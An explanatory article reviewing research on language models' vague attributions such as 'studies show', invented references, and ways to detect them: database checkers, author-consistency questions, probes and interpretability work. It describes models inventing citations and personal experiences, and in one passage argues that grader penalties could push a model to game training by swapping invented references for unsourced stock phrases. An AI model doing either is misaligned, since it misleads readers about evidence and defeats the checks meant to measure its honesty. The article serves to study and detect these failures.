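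Wikipedia's editors regard vague attribution as a sign of machine writing. heise online's *Weasel words and co* describes a guide they based on their experience of reading and editing many AI-generated texts. The blogger defaanged, in *wikipedia how to spot ai generated writing*, quotes the guide's warning that chatbots often present the view of one or two sources as widely held, or mention several "scholars" while citing one person. This complaint is more precise than one about overuse, and an editor can check it by counting the sources. But editors mostly notice the texts that are obviously machine-written, so we can't judge from their experience how common the fault is.

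There is firmer evidence that models repeat themselves in general. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared collections of model and human text of about eight million words each. Distinct four-word sequences made up 69% of all four-word sequences in the model text and 89% in the human text. A model that reuses wording this much could easily reuse "studies have shown that" as well, but the figures cover every sort of phrase.

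### Twice as many evidentials, and twice as much of everything else

For *Metadiscourse in ChatGPT-generated and human-written research articles in linguistics*, Pham (2026) had ChatGPT write 100 articles on the same topics as 100 published ones. The ChatGPT articles contained 34.5 evidentials per 10,000 words, compared with 16.7 in the published ones.

Evidentials were about twice as frequent in ChatGPT's articles as in the human ones, but so were the other markers that organise a text, which include transitions such as "however", signposts such as "in conclusion", explanations such as "for example" and pointers to other parts of the article. Evidentials therefore made up only a slightly larger share of these markers in ChatGPT's articles (23.3%) than in the human ones (22.6%).

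Length may explain much of the doubling. The prompt asked for 5,000 words, but ChatGPT's articles averaged about 2,300 and the published ones 7,300. An article that fits an introduction, method, results and discussion into 2,300 words needs more signposts per page. The human authors used more evidentials per article, 12 against ChatGPT's 8.

It is also unclear what those evidentials were, because Pham does not count references to unnamed studies separately. Pham defines the category as "mostly citation", and the prompt asked for APA style, which puts the author and year in the text. Both of Pham's examples name a work. The figures also do not show how many of ChatGPT's sources were real. Pham writes in the abstract that ChatGPT's articles often contain fictitious citations, but supports this with earlier research and gives no count.

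Twelve evidentials is suspiciously low for a 7,300-word linguistics article. Pham cites more works than that in the opening paragraph. Perhaps the search counted wording such as "according to" but not citations in brackets. The counts of other markers are also low compared with Jiang and Hyland's. The table gives both studies' results per 10,000 words, with Pham's articles on the left and Jiang and Hyland's essays on the right.

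| Marker | ChatGPT articles | Human articles | GPT-4 essays | Student essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("perhaps", "may") | 34.3 | 20.5 | 74.6 | 212.5 |
| Boosters ("clearly", "must") | 9.5 | 9.0 | 30.5 | 98.8 |
| Attitude markers ("unfortunately") | 2.4 | 2.8 | 16.8 | 32.2 |
| Self-mentions ("I", "our") | 0 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 32.0 |
| Total | 46.2 | 34.5 | 122.6 | 375.5 |

According to Jiang and Hyland, research articles contain more of these markers than GPT-4's essays did, which would mean more than 122.6 per 10,000 words. Pham found 34.5 in research articles, so the search apparently missed most of them. There is no way to tell whether it missed the same share in both sets, so the doubling of evidentials is weak evidence even about evidentials in general.

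The two studies also disagree about hedges. ChatGPT hedged more than researchers did in their articles but much less than the students did. Part of the difference between the students and GPT-4 comes from the word "would", which accounts for 599 of the students' 1,659 hedges and 18 of GPT-4's 543. Without it, the students still hedged nearly twice as often as GPT-4.

Other comparisons agree with the result for essays. Jiang and Hyland (2025), in *Rhetorical distinctions*, found fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's essays. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found more expressions of certainty and doubt in human writing. The evidence is less varied than it may appear, because *Rethinking AI in Writing Pedagogy* draws on five studies by the same two researchers.

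GPT-4's low scores for hedges and boosters mean that it often made claims with no marker of any kind, not that it used more stock phrases. "Suggest" counts as a hedge and "show" as a booster, so a model that constantly wrote "studies show" would score higher on these measures. An unmarked claim also leaves the reader without a source, but unlike "studies show", it doesn't imply that one exists.

### Appeals to experts and research

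Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. About half of those with access used it lightly or not at all, and the rest had it write much of the essay. A judge model labelled the kinds of argument in each text. Essays by heavy users appealed to expert opinion and statistics more often than essays by people without the model, who drew more on personal experience.

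The judge labels arguments rather than counting phrases, so an accurate summary of a famous study of income and happiness would get the same label as "experts agree". Abdulhai and colleagues did not check whether the experts or the statistics existed. They assigned access to the model at random, but participants decided how much to use it, and people who hand over an essay may differ from those who don't. The reported test statistics have opposite signs, −2.78 for expert opinion and 4.82 for statistics, although the researchers describe both differences as going in the same direction. They may have entered one comparison in reverse.

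Still, the result makes sense because a model, unlike a person, can't answer the question from its own life. Pronouns were about half as common in the essays the model had largely written, which fits a shift from phrases with "I" to phrases with "research".

In another experiment, though, models also invented personal experiences. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted model-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. After Reddit's moderators released the comments, *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a language model to code all 1,532. The model found an appeal to an outside source in 74.8% of them and a claim to personal experience in 64.7%. Earlier studies of human counter-arguments on the forum found that most made no claim to authority, and that those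 that did relied more on experience than on outside sources.

The gap is large, but the human figures come from different threads, as Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge. "Outside source" is also a broad category that includes laws and published material, and one of their examples begins with a reference to the rail networks of China and Russia. The model replies were not typical either, because the experimenters' software generated sixteen replies to each post and had a judge model choose the one to publish. If judges favor claims that seem to be backed by evidence, the selection alone would have raised the 74.8%.

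### When a stock phrase counts as good practice

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) examined whether the force of a text's rhetoric matches its evidence. The study compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It distinguished genuine markers of uncertainty from "performed" ones such as "deeply nuanced", which sound cautious but don't specify what is uncertain. The models used 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice as many as either human group. They used 0.242 genuine markers per sentence, fewer than the experts (0.283) but more than the other writers (0.182).

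"Studies suggest" falls on the genuine side. In fact, Bakhshi gives "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory" as an example of a well-supported way to put a claim. The sentence is suitably cautious, but it names no study. The main score in the paper is

divergence = R × P/(G + 1)

where R, P and G are the numbers of rhetorical devices, performed markers and genuine markers per sentence. A high score means that the rhetoric outruns the evidence. If a text with the models' average G of 0.242 gained an unsourced "studies suggest" in every fifth sentence, G would rise to 0.442 and the score would fall by 14%. The text would appear better grounded, although nobody had added a source.

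The prompt also told the models to "engage honestly with uncertainty", an instruction the human writers did not receive. Bakhshi thinks this reduced the models' performed hesitancy, but it could just as well have increased it. A language model did the coding, and the study did not formally test its reliability against human coders.

### Phrases in place of references

If stock phrases and references serve the same purpose, a model that gives fewer references might use more stock phrases. Two studies are relevant, though neither counted the phrases.

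*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), the ten-model audit described earlier, also includes 3,030 answers to prompts that did not request sources. A program found no formal reference in any of them. Naser concludes that requests for references cause models to invent them, and that models have no tendency to do so otherwise.

However, the prompts included a repeated instruction not to cite "specific papers, authors, or references". The result shows that models can follow such an instruction, but not what they do when the user doesn't mention citations.

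The program also registered a reference only if it had at least two of the following: an author with a year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or a volume with page numbers. It would therefore not count "Smith (2020) found", which meets one requirement, or "research shows", which meets none. The same instructions asked the models to explain "key findings" in their own words. Writing "studies have shown" is one of the easiest ways to report a finding without naming anyone, so the answers may well contain many such phrases. Counting them would be simple, and comparing the counts with those from answers in which the same models had to give references would show whether the phrases take the place of references.

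In *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, two versions of ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, varying how strictly the prompts demanded citations. Stricter demands were associated with a higher rate of invalid or inconsistent references. When the prompts imposed no such demands, the documents more often contained unsupported claims about concepts.

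One would expect this if a model that lacks evidence either invents a reference or omits one, depending on what the prompt requires. But the sample has only 36 documents from four systems, or about nine per system. Unsupported claims also do not always contain stock phrases, and many in GPT-4's essays are bare assertions.

### Easy to learn, hard to refute

Models plausibly learn to rely on stock phrases, though nobody has tested this directly. Kalai and colleagues point out that one-off details lead to errors that recurring patterns do not, and "studies show" is a recurring pattern with no details to fill in. It fits in front of almost any factual claim, so a model can use it without having learned anything about research on the subject.

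The phrase is also very hard to disprove because it gives the reader nothing to look up. It can even be true when the claim it introduces is false. If researchers run 100 trials of a treatment that has no effect, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, on average two or three trials will show a significant benefit by chance, and about as many will show significant harm. A writer could then truthfully say that "studies show" the treatment works, or that "studies show" it is harmful.

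If a grader penalises false references during training, a model scores better by leaving out any reference it is unsure of. Writing "studies show" instead carries no penalty, because the grader has no reference to check, and it may even raise the score if the grader favours answers that appear to have evidence. Stricter checking could therefore lead a model to replace invented references with stock phrases. Its measured rate of fabrication would fall, but readers would have no more real sources than before.

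The main objection is that the phrase may be the most honest thing a model can write. A model may have been trained on thousands of texts that make a claim, many of them reporting research, and still be unable to reproduce a single reference correctly. The multiple-choice tests by Zhong and colleagues suggest that models store more about papers than they can recall. "Studies show" would then accurately summarize the training text, and would be far better than citing a made-up article. So even if models clearly use the phrase more than people do, that would not show that they misuse it. It matters more whether they use it mainly when the studies exist.

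### How to find out

An experimenter could ask a model about claims that many studies support and about claims that nobody has studied, such as the effects of an invented herb, and count the stock phrases in both sets of answers. If the model writes "studies show" for 30% of the well-studied claims and 3% of the unstudied ones, the phrase is ten times as common where studies exist, and readers can treat it as some evidence that they do. If the second figure is 25%, the phrase is almost no evidence. The experimenter could ask people the same questions to get the missing human comparison.

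Phrases such as "studies show" are easy to count. Sapling's *ChatGPT's Favorite Phrases* describes a suitable method, which is to take about 24,000 human and ChatGPT examples, count every sequence of up to five words, and look for those that are common in one group and rare in the other. Someone would still have to read the surrounding text to see whether a source follows. The phrases should be counted per factual claim as well as per word, because a text that makes more claims has more occasions to mention evidence.

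Another test is to ask the model which studies the phrase refers to. If it names real ones that support the claim, the phrase was a summary. If it invents some, the phrase took the place of a reference that the model could not supply. If it names none, the result is ambiguous, since the model might be right that a finding is well established but unable to name the studies that established it. A person would then have to search the literature.

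To find out where the habit comes from, researchers could give the same prompts to a base model and its instruction-tuned version. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* reports that instruction-tuned models differed most from humans in style. For example, models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at two to five times the human rate. If stock phrases follow the same pattern, post-training probably accounts for much of their frequency.

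The experiment proposed earlier, with copies of one model trained on different rewards, would also test the argument about penalties. It would support the argument if a copy penalised for false references used more stock phrases than the others, and count against it if the numbers were equal.

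## How are references checked against bibliographic databases?

Unlike "studies show", a reference can be looked up, and software can do much of the checking. It searches records of published work for the title of each entry in a reference list and flags the entries it can't find. Xu and colleagues wrote such a program, CiteVerifier, for their benchmark of 13 models. They then ran it on 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security.

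### From printed entry to score

CiteVerifier has five steps and stops searching as soon as it finds a match.

1. **Parsing.** GROBID, a program for reading scholarly documents, splits the printed entry into authors, title, venue and year.
2. **Cache.** CiteVerifier looks for the title in its own file of references that it has already checked.
3. **Databases.** It searches a local copy of DBLP, a catalogue of computer science publications, and then Google Scholar.
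4. **Web search.** This can turn up technical reports and papers too new for the databases.
5. **Second parsing.** If all of this fails, a language model splits the entry again, in case GROBID cut the title in the wrong place, and the search starts over.

The program then compares the cited title with the closest title it found. It ignores the authors, venue and year, because Xu and colleagues were looking for works that don't exist, not for mistakes in references to real ones.

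The comparison uses *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Changing "cite" into "site" takes one. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, give a formula that turns the distance into a score:

similarity = 1 − d/max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

Here d is the edit distance, and |s₁| and |s₂| are the lengths of the two titles in characters. Identical titles score 1. Both teams set the threshold at 0.9.

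The title of a real paper, "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty", has 76 characters in lowercase without punctuation. If a reference has "certainty" instead of "uncertainty", the edit distance is 2 and the score is 1 − 2/76 = 0.97, so the reference passes.

Sixteen papers in the sample cite the same work as "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". The real title includes "data processing" and lacks "under data shift", so correcting the wrong one takes 16 insertions and 17 deletions, counting spaces. The longer title has 77 characters, so the score is 1 − 33/77 = 0.57, and CiteVerifier flags the reference. Xu and colleagues found that the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site where many AI conferences review papers, returns this wrong title. The researchers who cited it had probably copied it in good faith. The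 score measures spelling, so a change that reverses the meaning of a word can lower it less than a few extra words do.

To justify the threshold, Xu and colleagues report that only 0.4% of references in published papers scored 0.9 or lower, compared with 50.3% of the references that models generated. The first figure shows that the threshold rarely flags ordinary references. The second adds little, because it is the benchmark's rate of invalid references, which was calculated using the same threshold. The hand check described earlier, which confirmed 392 of 400 invalid references, is better evidence.

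A stricter matching threshold leaves more references for a person to check. Bienz and colleagues accept only a perfect match in one of six sources, which leaves about 5 to 10 per paper. CiteVerifier left about one for every 22 papers.

### How genuine references get flagged

Parsing errors can outweigh every other source of error. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, withdrew an earlier finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. The original program had read the papers as PDFs. Where a PDF had lost the space after a DOI, the program included the following text in the DOI, which then failed to resolve. It also mistook fragments of tables for references.

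İlter read the same reference lists again from the papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 supposed phantoms, and nine were in papers from which the first program had extracted no references.

Databases also lack some real works. In *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for tools that check references, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) found that language models with lookup tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 3.4 times as many genuine references with these tools as from memory. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a work only if every source lacks it or a record contradicts the entry, and having a person decide if just one source lacks it.

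ICLR (2026), a large AI conference, used a checker that also flagged real papers because the citing authors had translated the original non-English titles. Preprint titles can change between versions, which also makes them harder to match. Of the references that CiteVerifier flagged in published papers, 490 were to websites, blogs, code repositories and other sources that bibliographic databases don't cover.

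### How false references pass

A tool that compares only titles will accept a real title with invented authors. It will also accept an invented title that is close to a real one, as the "certainty" example shows. Lowering the threshold so that fewer genuine references are rejected also means that more fabricated ones are accepted.

Checking the identifier doesn't always expose a fabricated reference. İlter found a reference to Self-Refine, a real 2023 paper, with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Its preprint number was correct, so a program that only tests whether the number leads to the paper would accept the reference. Comparing authors works only if the search finds the right paper. İlter's automatic author comparison picked out four of the 13 fabricated references, in a group of 67 suspects that were mostly real.

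Databases also contain false entries. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar record for "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jail-breaking method for llms", supposedly from a 2024 conference. The conference published no such paper, yet at least two papers cite it. Google Scholar is one of the sources CiteVerifier uses, so a false record there can make a false reference look genuine.

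It is hard to say how many false references CiteVerifier misses. Xu and colleagues checked 400 of the published references that it had accepted and found nothing wrong. But up to 0.7% of accepted references could still be false, which would be about 16,000 of the 2.2 million, far more than the tool found. An accepted reference is therefore very likely to be real, but the tool could still have missed most of the false ones.

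### Why most flags are false alarms

CiteVerifier flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in published papers. (0.4% of 2.2 million would be about 8,800, but Xu and colleagues first removed errors from reading the PDFs, which presumably explains the difference.) Sixteen research assistants then spent about a month searching for the flagged works. They checked each reference at least twice, which averages more than 300 checks per assistant. Two researchers reviewed all the references the assistants judged invalid.

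The assistants found that 1,301 of the flagged references were genuine and 490 were to non-academic sources. The other 739, or 29% of those flagged, were invalid: 603 were untraceable and 136 were real works with seriously wrong details. In the benchmark, 98% of the tool's flags were right. The method of comparing titles was the same, but half of the benchmark's references were bad, compared with about one in 3,000 in the published papers.

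The effect of rarity follows from a formula:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

- **r** is recall, the share of bad references that the tool flags.
- **f** is the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine references that it flags.
- **p** is the share of all references that are bad.

Kim and colleagues' own tool, bibtex-updater, has a recall of 82% and a false-alarm rate of 5.1% on their benchmark. If 20 of 1,000 references are bad, it catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 50 of the other 980, so about one flag in four is correct. This share, the tool's precision, rises to 94% if half the references are bad and falls to about 2% at the 0.14% rate that İlter found.

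Kim and colleagues consider 2% a realistic share of bad references at a conference, but that looks high compared with the figures from İlter and CiteVerifier. They also warn that bibtex-updater may do better on their benchmark than elsewhere, because they developed the two together.

CiteVerifier wrongly flagged only about 0.08% of references, but most of its flags were still false alarms, so a very low false-alarm rate is worth more than a little extra recall. Adding a second stage can improve both measures. When bibtex-updater passed only its unresolved cases to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could run further searches, recall rose to 99% and the false-alarm rate fell to 3.7%, though this was on a benchmark made by bibtex-updater's own developers.

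### How the tools compare

Sakai and colleagues checked 17,842 papers from conferences on computational linguistics. They considered only references that mentioned one of those conferences or the preprint server arXiv, because these are easiest to trace. They searched for them in the ACL Anthology (the field's own archive), arXiv, DBLP and OpenAlex (an open index of research in all fields). The method flagged references in 2,950 papers, and a manual search confirmed at least one false reference in 295 of them, or 10%. They stopped checking a paper once they had found one false reference, so the precision per reference is unknown, and they did not measure recall.

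Of the papers with four or more flagged references, 77% contained a false one, compared with 5% of those with a single flag. Parsing errors and missing records rarely cause several flags in one paper. However, about two-thirds of the 295 papers had only one or two flags, so checking only those with the most flags would miss most of them.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCiteChecker*, turned the method into a toolkit that runs offline on a laptop, so reviewers don't have to upload confidential manuscripts. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested it alongside four other third-party tools. They used 104 references from three documents and had already identified 33 as faulty by hand. The table gives the recall and precision calculated from their counts. Crossref, which appears in most rows, is a registry of DOIs and the works they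 identify.

| Tool | Sources searched | Recall | Precision | Genuine references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP, ACL Anthology, web | 97% | 47% | 36 of 71 |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 94% | 48% | 34 of 71 |
| Hallucinator | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, arXiv, DBLP, PubMed and others | 88% | 51% | 28 of 71 |
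| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex | 73% | 31% | 53 of 71 |
| HalluCiteChecker | ACL Anthology, arXiv, DBLP | 55% | 47% | 20 of 71 |

Flagging all 104 references would have given a precision of 32%, so HalRef's flags were no better than chance in this test. This may be because HalRef is designed for papers in one layout. Searching more databases doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes, since HalluCiteChecker searches only three sources but raised the fewest false alarms.

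The test is small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one document. It also inflates the tools' precision, because nearly a third of the references were faulty. If only one in 100 were faulty, Hallucinator's precision would fall from 51% to about 2%.

RefChecker had the highest recall. Its developers, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, put the cost of one large scan at about four cents a paper in *Phantom References* (2026). If half of all genuine references need a second look, as in Badalova and Mayr's test, the human labour will cost far more than the scan.

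Most other figures come from people with a tool to promote. GPTZero puts its own checker's recall at 99%. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested that checker on 2,889 genuine and 467 faulty references from real manuscripts and found a recall of 72% and a precision of 20%. Shi, Sun and colleagues report a recall of 95% and a precision of 75% for their own tool. Li, Lin and Ma, who also have a rival tool, found in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) that GPTZero's recall and precision were both about 67% on references they had altered themselves.

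Chance or bias may have affected the competitors' results, but the competitors also defined faulty references differently. GPTZero says it leaves out errors that a human could plausibly make, whereas Shi and colleagues and Li and colleagues count a real paper with the wrong venue as faulty. Such differences can greatly affect results. Hallucinator, which relies mainly on titles and authors, had a recall of 88% in Badalova and Mayr's test but about 25% in Li and colleagues', where most of the faulty references had an error in some other field.

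Artificial test sets can also make tools look better than they are. GPT-5.2 raised no false alarms on a set that Shi and colleagues generated by altering real references, but it wrongly flagged 48% of the genuine references in a set from real manuscripts. Shi and colleagues argue that the two sets are equivalent because GPTZero caught 72% of the faulty references in both, but its false alarm rate rose from 17% on the artificial set to 47% on the manuscripts. The altered references may resemble real errors, but the genuine references in the artificial set were evidently much cleaner than those in manuscripts.

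Conferences have people check the references that software flags as possibly fabricated. ICLR's checker searched several databases and the web, and had what the organisers called a "significant false positive rate", though they gave no figure. Senior reviewers looked at the flagged references first, then the programme chairs checked them all. At least three people saw each affected paper before ICLR rejected it, and authors could appeal. ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, also had experts confirm each flag before it rejected papers it had already accepted.

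Li and colleagues later ran their tool on 807 false references from papers that ICLR had rejected, and it flagged 98.6% of them. But ICLR's own checker had already caught references of this kind, so the test doesn't measure how well the new tool detects those that ICLR missed.

### How to check one reference

A reader checking one suspicious reference can do better than any of these programs by trying several spellings and recognising a near match. The procedure below combines the steps that Xu, Bienz, Sakai and İlter describe.

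1. **Copy the entry exactly.** Look for damage from the PDF, such as a missing space, a broken word or an identifier that runs into the next word. Use the web version of the document if there is one.
2. **Open the DOI or preprint number.** Compare the title, all the authors, the venue and the year with the entry. A working link proves nothing if the page describes another paper or lists other authors.
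3. **Search for the full title in quotation marks.** Try at least two databases, including one for the field, such as PubMed for medicine or DBLP for computer science. Then search the web.
4. **Loosen the search.** Combine a few distinctive words from the title with one author's surname. If the work may not be in English, try the original language. For a preprint, look at earlier versions.
5. **Compare any near match field by field.** If the authors and venue agree and only the title is garbled, the reference is probably corrupted. Sakai and colleagues count it as false if at least two key details, such as title, authors, venue or pages, match no reliable source.
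6. **Go to the place cited.** Open the journal volume at the given pages, or read the contents list of the proceedings. One paper cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" from a 2021 conference. Searches found nothing, so Xu and colleagues went through the complete proceedings and confirmed that the paper was not there.
7. **Distrust bare records.** A Google Scholar entry with no abstract, full text or publisher's page may come from somebody else's reference list. Look for the work itself.
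8. **Ask the author for a copy or a link.** Unpublished reports, old theses and papers with restricted access may exist without leaving a trace online.

If none of these checks finds the reference, "not found" is a safer description than "fabricated". *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, sets a sensible standard for calling a reference fabricated. Repeated searches must find no matching publication, and the entry must also contain details that are demonstrably false. A reference to pages of a real journal that contain no article would meet this standard, but a database's failure to respond would not.

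## Can an invented reference be caught without looking it up?

Steven Schwartz, the lawyer behind the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the answer was yes. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more revealing check, which is to ask the model in several separate conversations who wrote the work. The model should name the same authors each time if it learned about a real work in training, but it will probably name different people if it made the title up, because it has no authors to recall.

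### Ask who wrote it

Agrawal and colleagues compared direct and indirect questions. The direct question, the same one Schwartz asked, was whether the reference exists. They put it to the model ten times and used the share of yes answers as the score. The indirect question was who wrote the reference. They asked it three times, had the same model estimate how far the lists of names overlapped, and used the average as the score. The indirect method comes from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask what a suspect was holding rather than whether it was a gun.

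One invented title was "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". Asked directly, the model said that the paper existed. Asked for the authors, it gave answers such as these:

- Mark Braverman, Ankit Garg, Denis Pankratov and Omri Weinstein
- Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai
- Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff

No name occurs twice, so every pair of lists has an overlap of 0 and the title scores 0. The third answer is not random, because Rao and Yehudayoff wrote a real textbook called *Communication Complexity and Applications*. If the model had named them every time, the invented survey would have scored 1 and passed the check.

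To test the method, Agrawal and colleagues had six models produce 1,000 computer science titles each and searched for every title on Bing. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen real reference scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For GPT-4, the author question scored 0.878 and the best version of the direct question scored 0.887. The author question did better than the direct question for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining both kinds of question worked best for every model. Neither kind worked well on GPT-3 or the smaller Llama models.

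The paper lists the author scores of 60 random GPT-4 titles.

| GPT-4's titles | Score 0 | Between 0 and 1 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 invented | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| 30 real | 2 | 9 | 19 |

A user who kept only titles scoring at least 0.5 would keep 21 of the real ones and 3 of the invented ones. GPT-4 had invented 46.8% of its titles, and at these rates the filter would cut that share to about 11% but also remove 30% of the real works. This makes it reasonably useful for screening a model's suggestions but poorly suited to checking a finished bibliography, where it would wrongly flag about 15 of 50 genuine references.

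Invented titles tend to pass when they resemble a famous one. GPT-4 made up "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and attributed it three times out of three to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. Real works fail when the model can't recall their authors. Of 30 real titles from ChatGPT, eight scored 0, including *Handbook of Imaging Materials*. Models get authors wrong more often than any other detail, and *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* treats finding a source and attributing it as separate abilities. An unstable author list is therefore weak evidence against a work that few people cite.

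Checking references by questioning GPT-4 cost about $74 per 1,000 titles, while Bing searches cost $25 per 1,000. Agrawal and colleagues accept that a publication index would be more accurate. They chose references because these are easy to check, and hoped the method would also work for claims that are harder to look up.

### Probes

Asking a model questions reveals only its output. Researchers who have its weights can also examine the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. A *linear probe* multiplies each of these numbers by a coefficient learned from labelled examples, adds the results and converts the sum into the probability that a detail is wrong.

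Chen and colleagues trained probes on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of the models whose references they had checked field by field. They trained a separate probe for each field and tested it on topics left out of its training data. Within a field, the AUC ranged from 0.812 to 0.922. When they applied a probe to a different field, such as the title probe to years, the AUC fell to between 0.46 and 0.59, which is close to guessing. They conclude that the model represents errors in each field separately.

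A probe trained only on titles may fail on years simply because titles are made of words and years of digits. The model's internal numbers differ a great deal between the two, whether or not the details are correct. Probes also transferred between fields noticeably better in a second model, Mistral Small, so the separation between fields is not a general fact about language models.

A single probe can detect several kinds of invented detail if its training examples include them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on long answers full of names, dates, places and citations. Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, labelled each item as supported or not. On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.87, and 0.90 when they also trained small additions to the model. Semantic entropy, the best-known alternative,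 reached 0.71. It samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary, much like the author question.

These probes work while the model is writing, so the software can stop an answer when a probe flags a likely invention. But the probes' labels were rough. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items, and in a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Obeso and colleagues included prompts that asked for citations, but their main results combine all kinds of detail, so the 0.90 doesn't measure how well the probes detect invented references specifically.

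Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini cannot run such probes on those models, because the developers don't release the weights. But Obeso and colleagues found that a probe trained on one model also detects inventions in text written by another, so a reader may be able to check a closed model's answer by feeding it into an open model and running the probe there. If that works, the probe must be responding to the text or to information stored in the open model, rather than to information stored in the closed one.

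### Switching neurons off

Chen and colleagues then looked for individual neurons, the network's computing units, that were more active when a field was wrong. Out of 1.77 million, they selected between 30 and 224 for each field. They switched the selected neurons off, or multiplied their activity by four, and had the model write references again. The table shows the percentage of correct entries in each field when they altered that field's neurons and, for comparison, when they altered random neurons.

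| Field | No change | Own neurons off | Random neurons off | Own neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 59.9 | 4.7 |
| Authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 40.8 | 27.7 |
| Venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 35.2 | 31.6 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 49.1 | 38.1 |

Accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points for titles and 6.2 for authors. It hardly changed for DOIs and fell for years and venues, so the abstract's claim of an improvement "across fields" is too strong. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so 6.5 points amounts to six or seven titles. The selected neurons did better than random ones in four fields out of five, but the result just misses statistical significance (p = 0.062).

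A result that Chen and colleagues call unexpected casts further doubt on the gains. Multiplying the DOI neurons by four should have made the references worse. DOI accuracy did fall, but accuracy rose in all four other fields, and author accuracy reached 23.7%, the same as when the author neurons were switched off. Changes of about six points may simply result from disturbing this model in any way and measuring a sample of 100 references.

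The drop in title accuracy to 4.7% is too large to be chance, and Chen and colleagues regard it as their clearest evidence of cause and effect. But they never multiplied randomly chosen neurons by four for comparison, so we can't tell whether the selected neurons promote false titles in particular or whether the model writes badly when any neurons are amplified that much.

### A familiar name

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on why Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question when it could decline. The researchers identified *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One group of features, active by default, pushes the model towards saying that it lacks the information. Features for familiar people and subjects suppress this group. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines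 when asked about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name. When the researchers artificially activated the familiarity features, the model said that Batkin played chess.

The same thing can happen without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. The familiarity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For a less well-known scientist, the model declined from the start and made up an answer only when the researchers switched the features on.

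According to Anthropic, recognising a name turns off the model's tendency to decline, even if it has no other information about the person. The model then has to give an answer, so it produces a likely one. A fairly well-known author may therefore be a riskier subject than an unknown one. The same mechanism might explain why models fill long reading lists with invented papers, since a model can recognise "federated learning" as a subject even if it can recall only three papers on it, but nobody has traced the mechanism in that case.

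The paper attributed to Karpathy is real but was written by someone else, so a title search would find it and only checking the author would reveal the mistake. The evidence is also limited to a few short prompts and one older model. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and some interventions failed. For instance, activating the features for unknown names did not stop the model from answering about Jordan. Ferrando et al. (2024) separately support the account. They found internal signals for whether a model recognises a person or a film, and used them to make it refuse questions about people it knew.

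### Agreement between models and between runs

Users without access to a model's internals can look for invented references by comparing several answers to the same request. Naser did this with the ten-model audit. Of the titles that only one model named, 16.5% matched a database record, compared with 87.4% of those named by two models and 95.6% of those named by three or more. The pattern was similar when a single model answered the same prompt three times. Titles that appeared in at least two runs matched 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for those that appeared in only one.

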